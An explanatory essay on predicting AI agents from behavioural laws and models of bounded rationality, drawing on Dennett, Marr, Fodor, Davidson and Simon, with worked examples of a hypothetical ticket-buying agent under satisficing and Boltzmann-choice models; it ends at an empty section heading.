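# Predicting AI agents from behavioural laws and bounded rationality

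## What is a behavioural law of an AI agent?

A behavioural law of an AI agent is a rule that predicts what the agent will do from what it seems to want, what it knows and how much it can work out. People already reason this way about animals and one another, but a behavioural law is stated exactly enough to test. An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions towards some end, such as a chess program or a language model given a task and a set of software tools. Engineers build most such systems today by training a neural network rather than writing out by hand how the system should choose. The network's way of choosing is held in millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights. Another way to predict what a learned agent will do is to study these weights and the calculations that use them.

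### From training to weights

A neural network turns numbers that represent an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question, into numbers that represent an output. It does this through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program then gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it further with examples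 of good answers and rewards for success at tasks, but nobody decides at any stage what a particular weight is for.

A network's weights and architecture determine its output, or at least the probability of each possible output where the system picks its words partly at random. But working out the output from the weights means carrying out the network's arithmetic, which is the same as running it. The weights are also hard to interpret. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and parameters often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful functions. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but that this formula, though complete, would be useless for explaining what the network does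 in a given context. Researchers can find structure inside a network, mostly by altering its internal activity and watching what changes, but this takes a lot of work and requires access that outsiders often lack.

### The chess program and the cash register

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked in *Intentional Systems* how a person might predict a chess computer's moves, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

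From the physical stance, the predictor uses the machine's actual state and the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be pointless labour in practice. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine doesn't respond because it is unplugged. From the design stance, the predictor knows the program or the function of each part, and assumes that every part performs its function, whatever it is made of. From the intentional stance, the predictor treats the machine as a rational agent. For a chess computer, the predictor ascribes goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (the position, the rules) to it, then predicts that it will make the most reasonable move.

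By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and a human opponent did best to treat the machine like an intelligent player. He left aside whether the program really has beliefs. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to the machine helps to predict what it does. He called such predictions "very precarious". The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or the position may allow several equally good moves. The predictor may also play worse than the machine and so fail to find the best move, though they can still predict that the machine will win. Finally, a design flaw can upset the prediction without any warning visible to someone who treats the machine as an intelligent player.

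According to Dennett, the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. He imagined a planet of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can work out what they need and expect them mostly to do what serves those needs. Training gives a comparable reason to think learned agents are well designed, because it adjusts their weights according to how well they serve an objective. However, this reason applies only to the kinds of situations covered by the training. Selection for good moves in ordinary chess positions doesn't guarantee good moves in positions that never occur in ordinary play.

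While Dennett was concerned with prediction, the vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, asked what it takes to understand a machine that processes information. He described three levels of explanation, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level, the computational one, states what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level gives the representation and the procedure, for instance Arabic numerals added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware. Different hardware can carry out the same procedure, so a child with a pencil may add in the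 same way as the register's circuits.

Marr thought the top level was the most important. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of the feathers makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He also noted that physicists describe gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for every particle. But when Marr (1982) considered in *Vision* whether the levels are really independent, his answer was "Not really", because the choice of procedure depends on the hardware as well as the task. Different procedures also tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, so patterns of error that anyone can observe from outside are evidence about the procedure, one level below the task.

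In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models. At the top level, they start from the training objective, which they consider one of the few things people understand well about these systems, because people wrote it. They concede that procedure and hardware are harder to separate in neural networks.

### Three kinds of law

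A behavioural law, then, is a regularity that links an agent's situation, goals, beliefs or limits to what it does, without mention of its weights. It may be statistical and it may have exceptions. It has to reach beyond the record from which someone drew it, or it is only a summary. A weights-level explanation, by contrast, accounts for the behaviour through the network's parameters, its internal activity and the computations they carry out. (Whether a law of the psychological sort can be true of a system whose weights already fix its every move is a question that philosophers dispute.)

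Some behavioural laws describe how an agent chooses. One such law is that the agent takes the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. If an agent can choose between a sure 40 dollars and a 50% chance of 100 dollars, the law predicts that it will take the gamble, which has an expected value of 50 dollars. Ku and colleagues report experiments in which language models followed this law almost completely when they reasoned in writing before choosing. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy, and they sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. A statement of the law for these models should therefore include the condition that they reason in writing first.

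A law of learning links the evidence an agent has seen to what it does next. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Suppose the examples in a prompt could come from either of two rules, one of them nine times as common as the other in the model's training text. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds before the evidence by how many times better the evidence fits one rule than the other. If the model learns as Bayes' rule prescribes, it will favour the common rule until the examples fit the rare one more than nine times as well. An experimenter can test this prediction without referring to the model's weights, by adding examples one at a time. Ku and colleagues cite several studies that build Bayesian models of language models, including one that inferred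 GPT-4's prior expectations from its predictions.

Some behavioural laws are statistical and describe how often a model succeeds or fails. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-4, among other models. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. When decoding a simple cipher, it succeeded in 51% of cases if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so we shouldn't expect the same figures from current systems. The result is still a very good example of a behavioural law, because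 the researchers derived the prediction from the training objective before running the experiment. The law concerns rates, so no single right or wrong answer could refute it.

### Why not simply run the model?

Anyone with access to a model can give it an input and see how it responds, whereas nobody can run a person through a decision in advance. Marr complained that running an early AI program was often the only way to find out whether it would handle a particular case. But a run tests only one input, and if the model picks its words partly at random, the run shows only one of the possible responses. Testing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different prompts of a hundred tokens. And if an agent sends payments or deletes files, its first run in the real setting may be the event that someone wanted to foresee. A behavioural law covers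 inputs that nobody has tried, though it can be wrong about them and needs to be checked with trial runs.

Beyond trial runs, the evidence available to an observer depends on their access to the agent. With behaviour-only access, the observer sees only inputs and outputs. Ku and colleagues note that people outside the company that made the system are often in this position, since many companies release neither weights nor training data. The observer can still learn things from outputs that the agent's direct answers don't show. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 cautioned against stereotypes when asked whether women are poor at management. But when given a list of words to pair with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding" and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". An observer who had collected only the direct answers would have predicted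 these pairings badly.

Someone who knows the training data can estimate which cases the agent has seen often, rarely or never, and so where it is likely to make mistakes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can show a plan before the agent acts on it. But the written reasoning is itself an output, and it may not match the computation behind the action. Someone who has the weights can run the model as often as they like, inspect its internal activity and experiment on it. Observers don't gain these kinds of access in a fixed order. For example, someone who downloads a model with open weights may know almost nothing about its training data.

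### Familiar cases and new kinds of case

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent was trained or observed and those in which it now acts. A successful prediction proves more if it was made across such a shift. Suppose an observer derives a law from GPT-4's counts of letters in some lists, and the law also predicts the counts in similar lists that the observer had set aside. This shows that the law does more than fit the data it was derived from, but not that it will hold when the same model counts people in a photograph or tracks a shop's stock over several weeks. Such new kinds of case are usually the ones that matter to someone about to deploy an agent.

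An observer who does not know what an agent was trained on cannot tell from the look of a case whether it is familiar to the agent. Millière and Buckner discuss false-belief tests, which ask what a character in a story will think or do when the character's idea of the facts is out of date. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on the classic versions, but the performance of language models dropped sharply when another researcher changed small details in ways that still called for the same inference. The altered stories look much the same to a human reader, but they were evidently different for the models, perhaps because the classic versions were in the training text. GPT-4 likewise did much worse on programming-contest problems that were missing from its training data than its reported results suggested. Both models are now old, but the difficulty remains for any agent whose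 training data the observer does not know.

A bare list of past errors gives little reason to expect anything in a new kind of case. A law is more likely to hold there if it rests on something the agent carries from case to case, such as its goal and the limits of its information and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* objected to the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows all his options and calculates the best. It proposed instead an agent whose rationality is compatible with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. In Simon's example, a person selling a house may settle on 15,000 dollars as acceptable and take the first offer above it, whereas a perfect calculator would weigh every offer that might still come. Simon also applied the idea to two chess positions, where eight further moves by each side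 allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than a hundred. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and now covers theories of how agents do decide, theories of how they should, standards for judging their decisions, and a range of formal models. Prediction calls for theories of how agents do decide, which rely heavily on the agents' limits. For example, an observer who knows that the seller will take the first offer above 15,000 dollars can predict the sale of a house that is not yet on the market.

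## Can psychological laws hold of a system whose weights fix what it does?

Compatibilism about levels is the view that a psychological law can be true of a system, and can explain what the system does, even though the system's low-level workings fully fix its behaviour. On this view, a law about what a language model wants or believes need not be redundant if the model's weights settle its behaviour. The word "compatibilism" comes from the free will debate, where compatibilists think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In *Mental Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson treated the two problems as related. He began with Kant's view that philosophy can give up neither human freedom nor natural necessity, and so has to show that they don't contradict each other. He then asked a similar question about thoughts and decisions, which cause physical events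 and yet seem to escape physical law.

Compatibilism about levels requires only that two descriptions of one system can both be correct, so it can apply to a machine that isn't free or conscious.

### One law, many mechanisms

The classic case for the view comes from Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*. His target was the idea that every true law of economics, psychology or any other science must reduce to a law of physics. Suppose psychology has a law that states of kind S<sub>1</sub> bring about states of kind S<sub>2</sub>. A reduction in the strict sense needs three further laws:

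- S<sub>1</sub> occurs exactly when a physical state of kind P<sub>1</sub> occurs.
- S<sub>2</sub> occurs exactly when a physical state of kind P<sub>2</sub> occurs.
- P<sub>1</sub> brings about P<sub>2</sub>.

Fodor thought that the pairings in the first two lines would rarely exist. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good because people spend worn coins and hoard sound ones. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and a physical description that covered all of these would be a long, shapeless list. The features that payments share, and that make the law worth stating, aren't physical. He expected the same of psychology, since a computer with no neurons might fit a psychological description that also fits a person.

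This picture also shows how a psychological law can have exceptions when physics has none. S<sub>1</sub> can take several physical forms, most of which lead to a state that counts as S<sub>2</sub>. If one of them doesn't, the law fails whenever S<sub>1</sub> takes that form, and the physical details explain why. Economists could try to remove the exceptions from their own laws by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general law of money.

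A hypothetical shopping agent buys the cheapest suitable ticket whenever a user asks it to save money. Two such agents, trained from different random starting weights, might both follow this law while using different internal computations to compare prices. One of them might fail when a website spells out a price in words, because the network activity those words produce never leads to a comparison. An observer can keep the law and note the exception, and someone who studies the weights may be able to explain why it occurs.

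Fodor's argument has lost some of its authority since 1974. Sober (1999) criticised the inference from many physical realisations to the failure of reductionism. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* disputes the premise, arguing that the evidence that the same psychological states have many physical realisations is much weaker than Fodor assumed. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, object that an autonomous psychology is hard to reconcile with the success of cognitive science, which draws on several levels at once. These are good objections to the claim that psychology must be independent of the sciences below it. They are much weaker against compatibilism, which needs the psychological law to be true but doesn't need it to be irreducible. If researchers found a single mechanism behind every thrifty purchase, the law about thrifty purchases would still hold, and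 they would understand it better. Similarly, physicists went on using temperature after they had explained it by the motion of molecules.

### Patterns that save work

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test for whether a pattern, such as a psychological one, is real or only in the eye of the observer. He printed frames of 900 dots by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones along each row, and let random noise spoil some of the dots. One can send such a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers), or send the rule with a list of exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

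In information theory, the exceptions to a rule can be measured by the bits needed to record them. An efficient code needs about 73 bits on average to record which dots the noise flipped if it flips one in a hundred, and about 730 bits if it flips a quarter. If it flips half, the code needs the full 900 bits and the rule saves nothing. So a pattern can be real despite many errors, as long as the rule still saves bits.

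Dennett then turned to a world in which a single rule fixes everything. John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying the rule. Yet people who watch it soon start talking about "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid, and "eaters" that consume them, even though no cell ever moves. In principle, one could build a universal computer from such parts. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells, which at a millimetre per cell would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

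Suppose this computer plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by tracing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by looking at the position and working out White's best move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machine. But it takes far less work, and it would be odd to call the chess description false because the cells obey a simpler rule.

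The comparison with a language model is imperfect because running a model on a known prompt takes only seconds, so a law saves work mainly on prompts that nobody has tried.

Dennett also suggested why such patterns might appear in a system without anyone putting them there. Selection tends to preserve good rules, and a system can conform to a good rule without containing a copy of it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Training may similarly produce a network that compares prices sensibly without any statement of the principle in its weights.

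His test is fairly permissive, however, because it doesn't limit how much ingenuity an observer can use to read the pattern off the system. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. When a system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. The criterion would count against an observer who insists that an agent wants to save money and invents a new false belief to explain away each extravagant purchase.

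### Exceptions that psychology cannot list

Davidson had a different reason to doubt that psychology has laws like those of physics. He accepted that mental events cause physical ones, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. But he denied that there are strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. He argued that these claims are consistent because an event falls under a law only under a particular description. A decision is also a physical event, and a strict law covers it when it is described in physical terms, but not when it is described as a decision.

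Davidson argued that belief can't be defined purely in terms of behaviour, because each correction to the definition brings in another belief or intention. If a man says "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, means to answer and takes the sounds as a question. An interpreter can also make sense of a person's beliefs and desires only by finding them mostly consistent and reasonable, and must be ready to revise earlier attributions as new evidence comes in. Physics has no such requirement, so Davidson concluded that no exact laws can connect mental and physical descriptions.

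An observer of the shopping agent faces the same difficulty. The agent buys the cheapest ticket if it noticed the price, understood the request and didn't think the offer was a fraud. Any list of such conditions, written in terms of what the agent notices and believes, will probably be incomplete. Some failures will have causes that can't be described in those terms, such as a price spelled out in words.

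This rules out a psychology as exact as mechanics, but prediction doesn't need one. Davidson himself said that if events of one sort have usually gone with events of another, this is often good reason to expect further cases "roughly in proportion". He thought most practical knowledge and most science were of this kind. He distinguished between rough rules that people can sharpen indefinitely by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, and rough rules that they can make exact only by moving to a different vocabulary. Psychological laws are of the second kind. An observer who uses them should therefore state how often they fail, and expect some failures however carefully the laws are worded.

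But Davidson also wrote that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single mental event described in mental terms. Likewise, a complete record of a network's activity doesn't include a description of the agent as trying to save money, so someone has to connect the numbers with that description.

### Does the goal do any work?

Jaegwon Kim's objection concerns causes rather than exactness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to the view that behaviour has distinct mental causes as well as sufficient physical ones. Applied to the shopping agent, the objection is that its goal of saving money can't change unless its internal activity does, and that activity is enough on its own to produce the purchase. On this argument, the goal has nothing left to cause, and a law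 that cites the goal attributes to it what the activity caused.

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being enough to produce an effect is not the same as causing it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at red things and at nothing else. It pecks at a crimson target. Crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at scarlet too, so to name crimson as the cause would be misleading. What made the difference was that the target was red. On their definition, a property F makes the difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

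1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Redness passes both conditions, whereas crimson fails the second.

They apply the definition to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The prediction used average firing rates, and many different firing sequences give the same average. If the sequence on one occasion had been slightly different, the monkey would presumably have had the same intention and reached for the same target. If so, the intention, rather than the exact firing sequence, made the difference to where the monkey reached.

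List and Menzies think that the lower level can also make the difference. If a trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, the exact shade would make the difference, rather than redness. In other cases, both the goal and the exact internal state make a difference, because the effect would vanish if the goal took any slightly different internal form. To tell which kind of case the shopping agent is, researchers can try to find out whether it would still have bought the cheapest ticket if its goal had taken a slightly different form inside the network, since they can alter a network's activity as precisely as they like.

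The reply has two weak points. First, its conclusions depend on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the nearest alternative to a crimson target were a green one, crimson would make a difference after all. Second, List and Menzies set aside probabilistic causes, but many language models generate words partly at random. Kim countered that causing an effect means producing it, not merely making a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has said clearly what "producing" means. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking contraceptive pills would produce his not getting pregnant.

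This dispute matters much less for prediction than for explanation. An agent's goal can't change without some change in its internal activity, so an observer who tracks the goal is tracking something tied to the behaviour, whether or not the goal is a cause.

### The same behaviour from a list of answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its makers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine seems intelligent to whoever talks to it, but Block denied that it has any intelligence, because it only finds the right entry. If he is right, behaviour alone can't establish that a system has a mind.

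As long as the conversation stays within the table, someone who treats the machine as a sensible speaker will predict it as reliably as they would the people who wrote the entries. A person who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually go on for another. If the table covers only one hour, the machine has no stored replies after that, and an observer who had seen only the first hour couldn't tell that it would be unable to continue.

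A complete table of replies is physically impossible, because the possible prompts of even a hundred tokens far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. A network with billions of weights must therefore produce most of its replies in some other way, though it can still have memorised some. Language models had trouble with altered false-belief stories, which suggests that they were relying partly on stored replies, as Block's machine does. His example therefore matters for prediction, but only where an observer extends a law beyond the cases that support it.

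Robert Cummins argued that even a psychological law that never failed wouldn't explain the effect it describes, because the effect is itself what needs explaining. For example, it would explain nothing to say that GPT-4 miscounted a particular list of 29 letters because it usually miscounts lists of 29. Making a summary shorter doesn't make it an explanation either. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file.

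But some behavioural laws also help explain the rates they report. McCoy and colleagues based their prediction on the training objective, which gives at least part of the reason for the effect. In Dennett's example, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or lettering matters less than changing what it means to passers-by. Saying that people came because they believed lunch was free also implies what would have kept them away. Similarly, saying that an agent bought a ticket because it took it to be the cheapest implies that noticing a cheaper one would have changed the purchase.

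Cummins can answer that nobody has yet said how the agent compares prices. That is correct, but such questions don't have to stop at any particular level. Williams and colleagues observe that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. Biologists, for example, can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step, or ask how it works and find channels opening and closing. "It reads the prices, then picks the lowest" is likewise a rough mechanism, and we can ask how each step works. I therefore think Cummins is right about laws that only record how often something happens, but wrong about laws that also support claims about what would have happened otherwise.

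### What does a chatbot want?

Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to the question of what a chatbot wants. It suits an observer who can see only the system's behaviour, because that behaviour is the evidence for its desires.

On a rival view, a language model has no wants or beliefs of its own and only passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences by arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on. They see a more serious challenge in novel reference, where a model uses a new name for a new thing. This is easier to explain if the model has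 wants and beliefs of its own.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also look inside the model, asking whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, and they support this with interpretability research. The dispositions matter more for prediction, because a model might represent prices accurately and still have no steady tendency to choose the cheaper option.

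Murray Shanahan objects that a chatbot plays characters. A model asked to answer as a miser will recommend the night bus, and the same model asked to answer as a spendthrift will recommend first class. The weights are the same in both conversations, so neither answer reveals what the model itself wants, and it may not want anything. A law based only on the miser's answers would fail once someone prompted the model to play a different character.

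I think this objection does more to change what the law should describe than to rule out a law. The observer can state a law for a character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to play, just as an audience can predict Hamlet without knowing anything about the actor. The observer then needs a second law for when that character gives way to another. This second law is harder to find because a long conversation or an unusual request may shift the character without anyone asking for it.

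Dennett describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella. Both predict her well over the years, but they disagree about some crucial decisions, and each dismisses their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had her real beliefs right. "It wants to help" and "it is playing an assistant who wants to help" could be rival interpretations of a model in the same way. They give the same predictions for ordinary requests, but may give different ones for a request that calls for a different character. An observer can at least test the model with such a request, whatever they conclude about its real desires.

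None of these arguments shows that a useful law exists for any given agent. Fodor, Dennett, and List and Menzies all leave it to investigation whether a particular system has a pattern worth stating. Dennett points out that astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. The same program produced all six of his frames, but the last had so much noise that the rule no longer shortened the description. An agent's behaviour could be like that frame, fixed in every detail by its weights but too irregular for any law about its goals to describe it more briefly than a list of what it did.

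## What do models of bounded rationality predict?

A model of bounded rationality uses an agent's goal and limits to predict what the agent will choose. If a shopping agent always found the best ticket, an observer could predict its choice just by knowing what the user counts as best. But real agents run out of time or computing power, or misjudge what they find, so the observer also needs to know how the agent falls short. The main models describe these failures differently, so they can make different predictions for agents with the same goal.

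### Stopping at good enough

The house seller in Simon's example takes the first acceptable offer, a strategy Simon later named satisficing. Predicting an agent's choice with this model requires knowing which options the agent considers, the order in which it examines them, and the threshold above which it finds an option satisfactory. The model predicts that the agent will choose the first option above the threshold.

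Suppose a satisficing shopping agent reads a list of tickets from the top and buys the first suitable one under 100 dollars. If a website lists tickets at 120, 95 and 80 dollars, the agent buys the 95-dollar ticket, whereas a perfect optimiser buys the 80-dollar one. If the website reverses the list, the satisficing agent buys the 80-dollar ticket and the optimiser's choice stays the same. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by shuffling the list.

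The accuracy of the forecast depends on how well the observer knows the order in which the agent examines its options. Simon noted that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. If the position contains two, it is hard to predict which one the player will choose, because there is no theory of the order in which players examine moves. A house seller's choice is easier to predict because the buyers arrive one after another.

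The threshold can also change. Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that it rises when an agent easily finds satisfactory options and falls when it struggles to find any. A persistent agent may instead keep its threshold and look for more options. A forecast based on an earlier threshold could therefore fail after the agent has met a run of poor options.

Simon also worked out that a fully informed house seller would set each day's threshold at the price the seller could expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting later thresholds the same way. Suppose the seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be 12,000, 15,000 or 18,000 dollars, and must sell within three days. On the last day the seller accepts any offer and gets 15,000 dollars on average, so the second day's threshold is 15,000. A seller who reaches the second day will get 18,000 dollars a third of the time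 and can otherwise expect 15,000, which averages 16,000. The first day's threshold is therefore 16,000 dollars, and the model predicts that the threshold will fall as the deadline approaches.

This calculation requires the seller to know how likely each future offer is. Simon thought ordinary sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. To predict an ordinary seller, an observer needs to know which offers the seller has already had.

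### Making costly mistakes less often

Satisficing forecasts a single choice, but many agents choose differently when they face the same options again. Boltzmann rationality is a model that gives each option a probability, with better options more likely:

P(a) = e<sup>βV(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>βV(b)</sup>

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the agent, and β (beta) sets how strongly value influences the choice. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, because a formula of the same form gives the probability that a molecule has a certain energy.

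Suppose the shopping agent can buy a ticket worth 1.0 to the user, one worth 0.8, or a useless one worth 0. If β is 5, the three exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 1, which add up to 204. Dividing each by 204 gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Other values of β give very different forecasts:

| β | Ticket worth 1.0 | Ticket worth 0.8 | Useless ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
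| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

An observer normally estimates β from the agent's past choices and then uses it to predict new ones. Interpreting β requires knowing the scale of the values, because β has to be a hundred times smaller if the observer measures them in cents instead of dollars. The model's main prediction is that agents make large mistakes less often than small ones. With β at 5, the agent often buys the second-best ticket but almost never the useless one.

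*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) mentions one possible explanation for such choices, due to the economist Daniel McFadden. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will follow the formula if its estimates contain random errors with a particular probability distribution.

Language models pick each token by applying a similar formula to scores that the network computes for the possible tokens. But these scores don't measure how valuable an outcome is to the user, so picking tokens this way doesn't make a language model Boltzmann-rational about tickets.

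A well-known flaw in the formula is that it treats duplicates as separate options. Suppose the website lists the best ticket twice, with the same seat at the same price. The exponentials are now 148.4, 148.4, 54.6 and 1, so each copy has a probability of about 0.42. The predicted chance that the agent buys the best ticket rises from 0.73 to 0.84, although its real options haven't changed. Duplicating bad options is worse, because if the website lists the useless ticket a hundred times, the formula predicts that the agent will buy a useless ticket about a third of the time.

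This happens because the ratio between the probabilities of any two options depends only on their values, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The best ticket must remain 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second-best, and so must its copy. An observer can merge identical options before applying the formula, but then has to decide which differences matter. Two seats in the same row may be the same option for one traveller and different options for another. The problem is greater when the options are whole plans, since one destination may have thousands of nearly identical routes and another only a few.

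### The cost of leaving a default

Ortega and Braun derived a more general version of the formula from the idea that departing from a default takes work. Their agent starts with a default policy, p<sub>0</sub>, which gives the probability of each choice before the agent considers the values. Considering them lets the agent move to a better policy, p, but the move takes work.

They assumed that the work needed to bring about an event depends only on how probable the event was beforehand, that less probable events take more work, and that the work for successive steps adds up. Halving the possibilities twice, for example, should take twice as much work as halving them once. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply while the work adds, the work has to be a logarithm of the probability. An event with probability p takes −(1/β) log p, where a larger β now means less work for the same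 event.

The agent then chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a)V(a) − (1/β) Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) log [p(a)/p<sub>0</sub>(a)]

The first part is the expected value of the agent's choice. The second part is the cost of departing from the default, which is zero if p and p<sub>0</sub> are the same. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. This means that V(a) − (1/β) log [p(a)/p<sub>0</sub>(a)] must have the same value for every option. Rearranging gives

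p(a) = p<sub>0</sub>(a) e<sup>βV(a)</sup> / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If all the options are equally likely by default, p<sub>0</sub> cancels out and the ordinary Boltzmann formula remains, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) also notes.

With β at 5, picking one of the three tickets at random has an expected value of 0.60 and no penalty. Always buying the best ticket has a value of 1.00 but a penalty of 0.22, which leaves 0.78. The Boltzmann policy has an expected value of 0.94 and a penalty of 0.10, which leaves 0.84. An agent penalised for departing from its default therefore does best if it sometimes buys a worse ticket. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) models bounded rationality as a similar trade-off between value and processing, faced by an agent with a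 fixed capacity for processing information.

The default policy can avoid the duplication problem. If the two copies of the best ticket split its original default probability of a third, so that each gets a sixth, their joint probability returns to 0.73. But the default also makes the model much easier to fit. For any goal and any set of choice probabilities above zero, an observer can find a default that makes the formula match those probabilities exactly. So the model can predict choices only if the observer gets the default from other evidence, such as the agent's choices when it can't see what the options are worth.

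Some chatbots have a default policy of this kind. Developers often include a stage of training that rewards a language model for good answers and penalises it for moving far from the probabilities it gave before that stage. The earlier version of the model is then the default policy, and anyone with access to it can run it. But the formula describes the best policy under that reward and penalty, which training may not reach.

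Ortega and Braun argue that an agent with little computing power doesn't have to solve this equation or reason about its limits at all. Finding the best trade-off would be harder than finding the best ticket. Instead, the agent can look at options at random until its resources run out and take the best one it has seen. An observer who doesn't know which options it saw can only give probabilities for its choice.

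If the shopping agent looks three times, each time at a random one of the three tickets and possibly at the same one again, it buys the best ticket 70% of the time, the second-best 26% and the useless one 4%. The first two figures are close to the Boltzmann forecast with β at 5, but the agent buys the useless ticket about seven times as often as forecast. Ortega and Braun proved that the difference between the two rules shrinks exponentially as the number of looks grows, and concluded that β can stand for the number of looks. The proof gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because with many looks both rules pick the best option almost every time and would agree anyway. For an agent that looks only a few times, the two rules can give quite different forecasts about bad options.

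Duplicating the best option helps an agent that searches at random. If the website lists the best ticket twice, an agent that looks at a random listing three times is more likely to see that ticket, which raises its chance of buying it from 70% to 88%. An agent that reads the whole list but misjudges the tickets has no such reason to change its behaviour when it sees an exact copy. An observer could therefore duplicate an option to find out which kind of mistake an agent makes.

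### The best program for a machine

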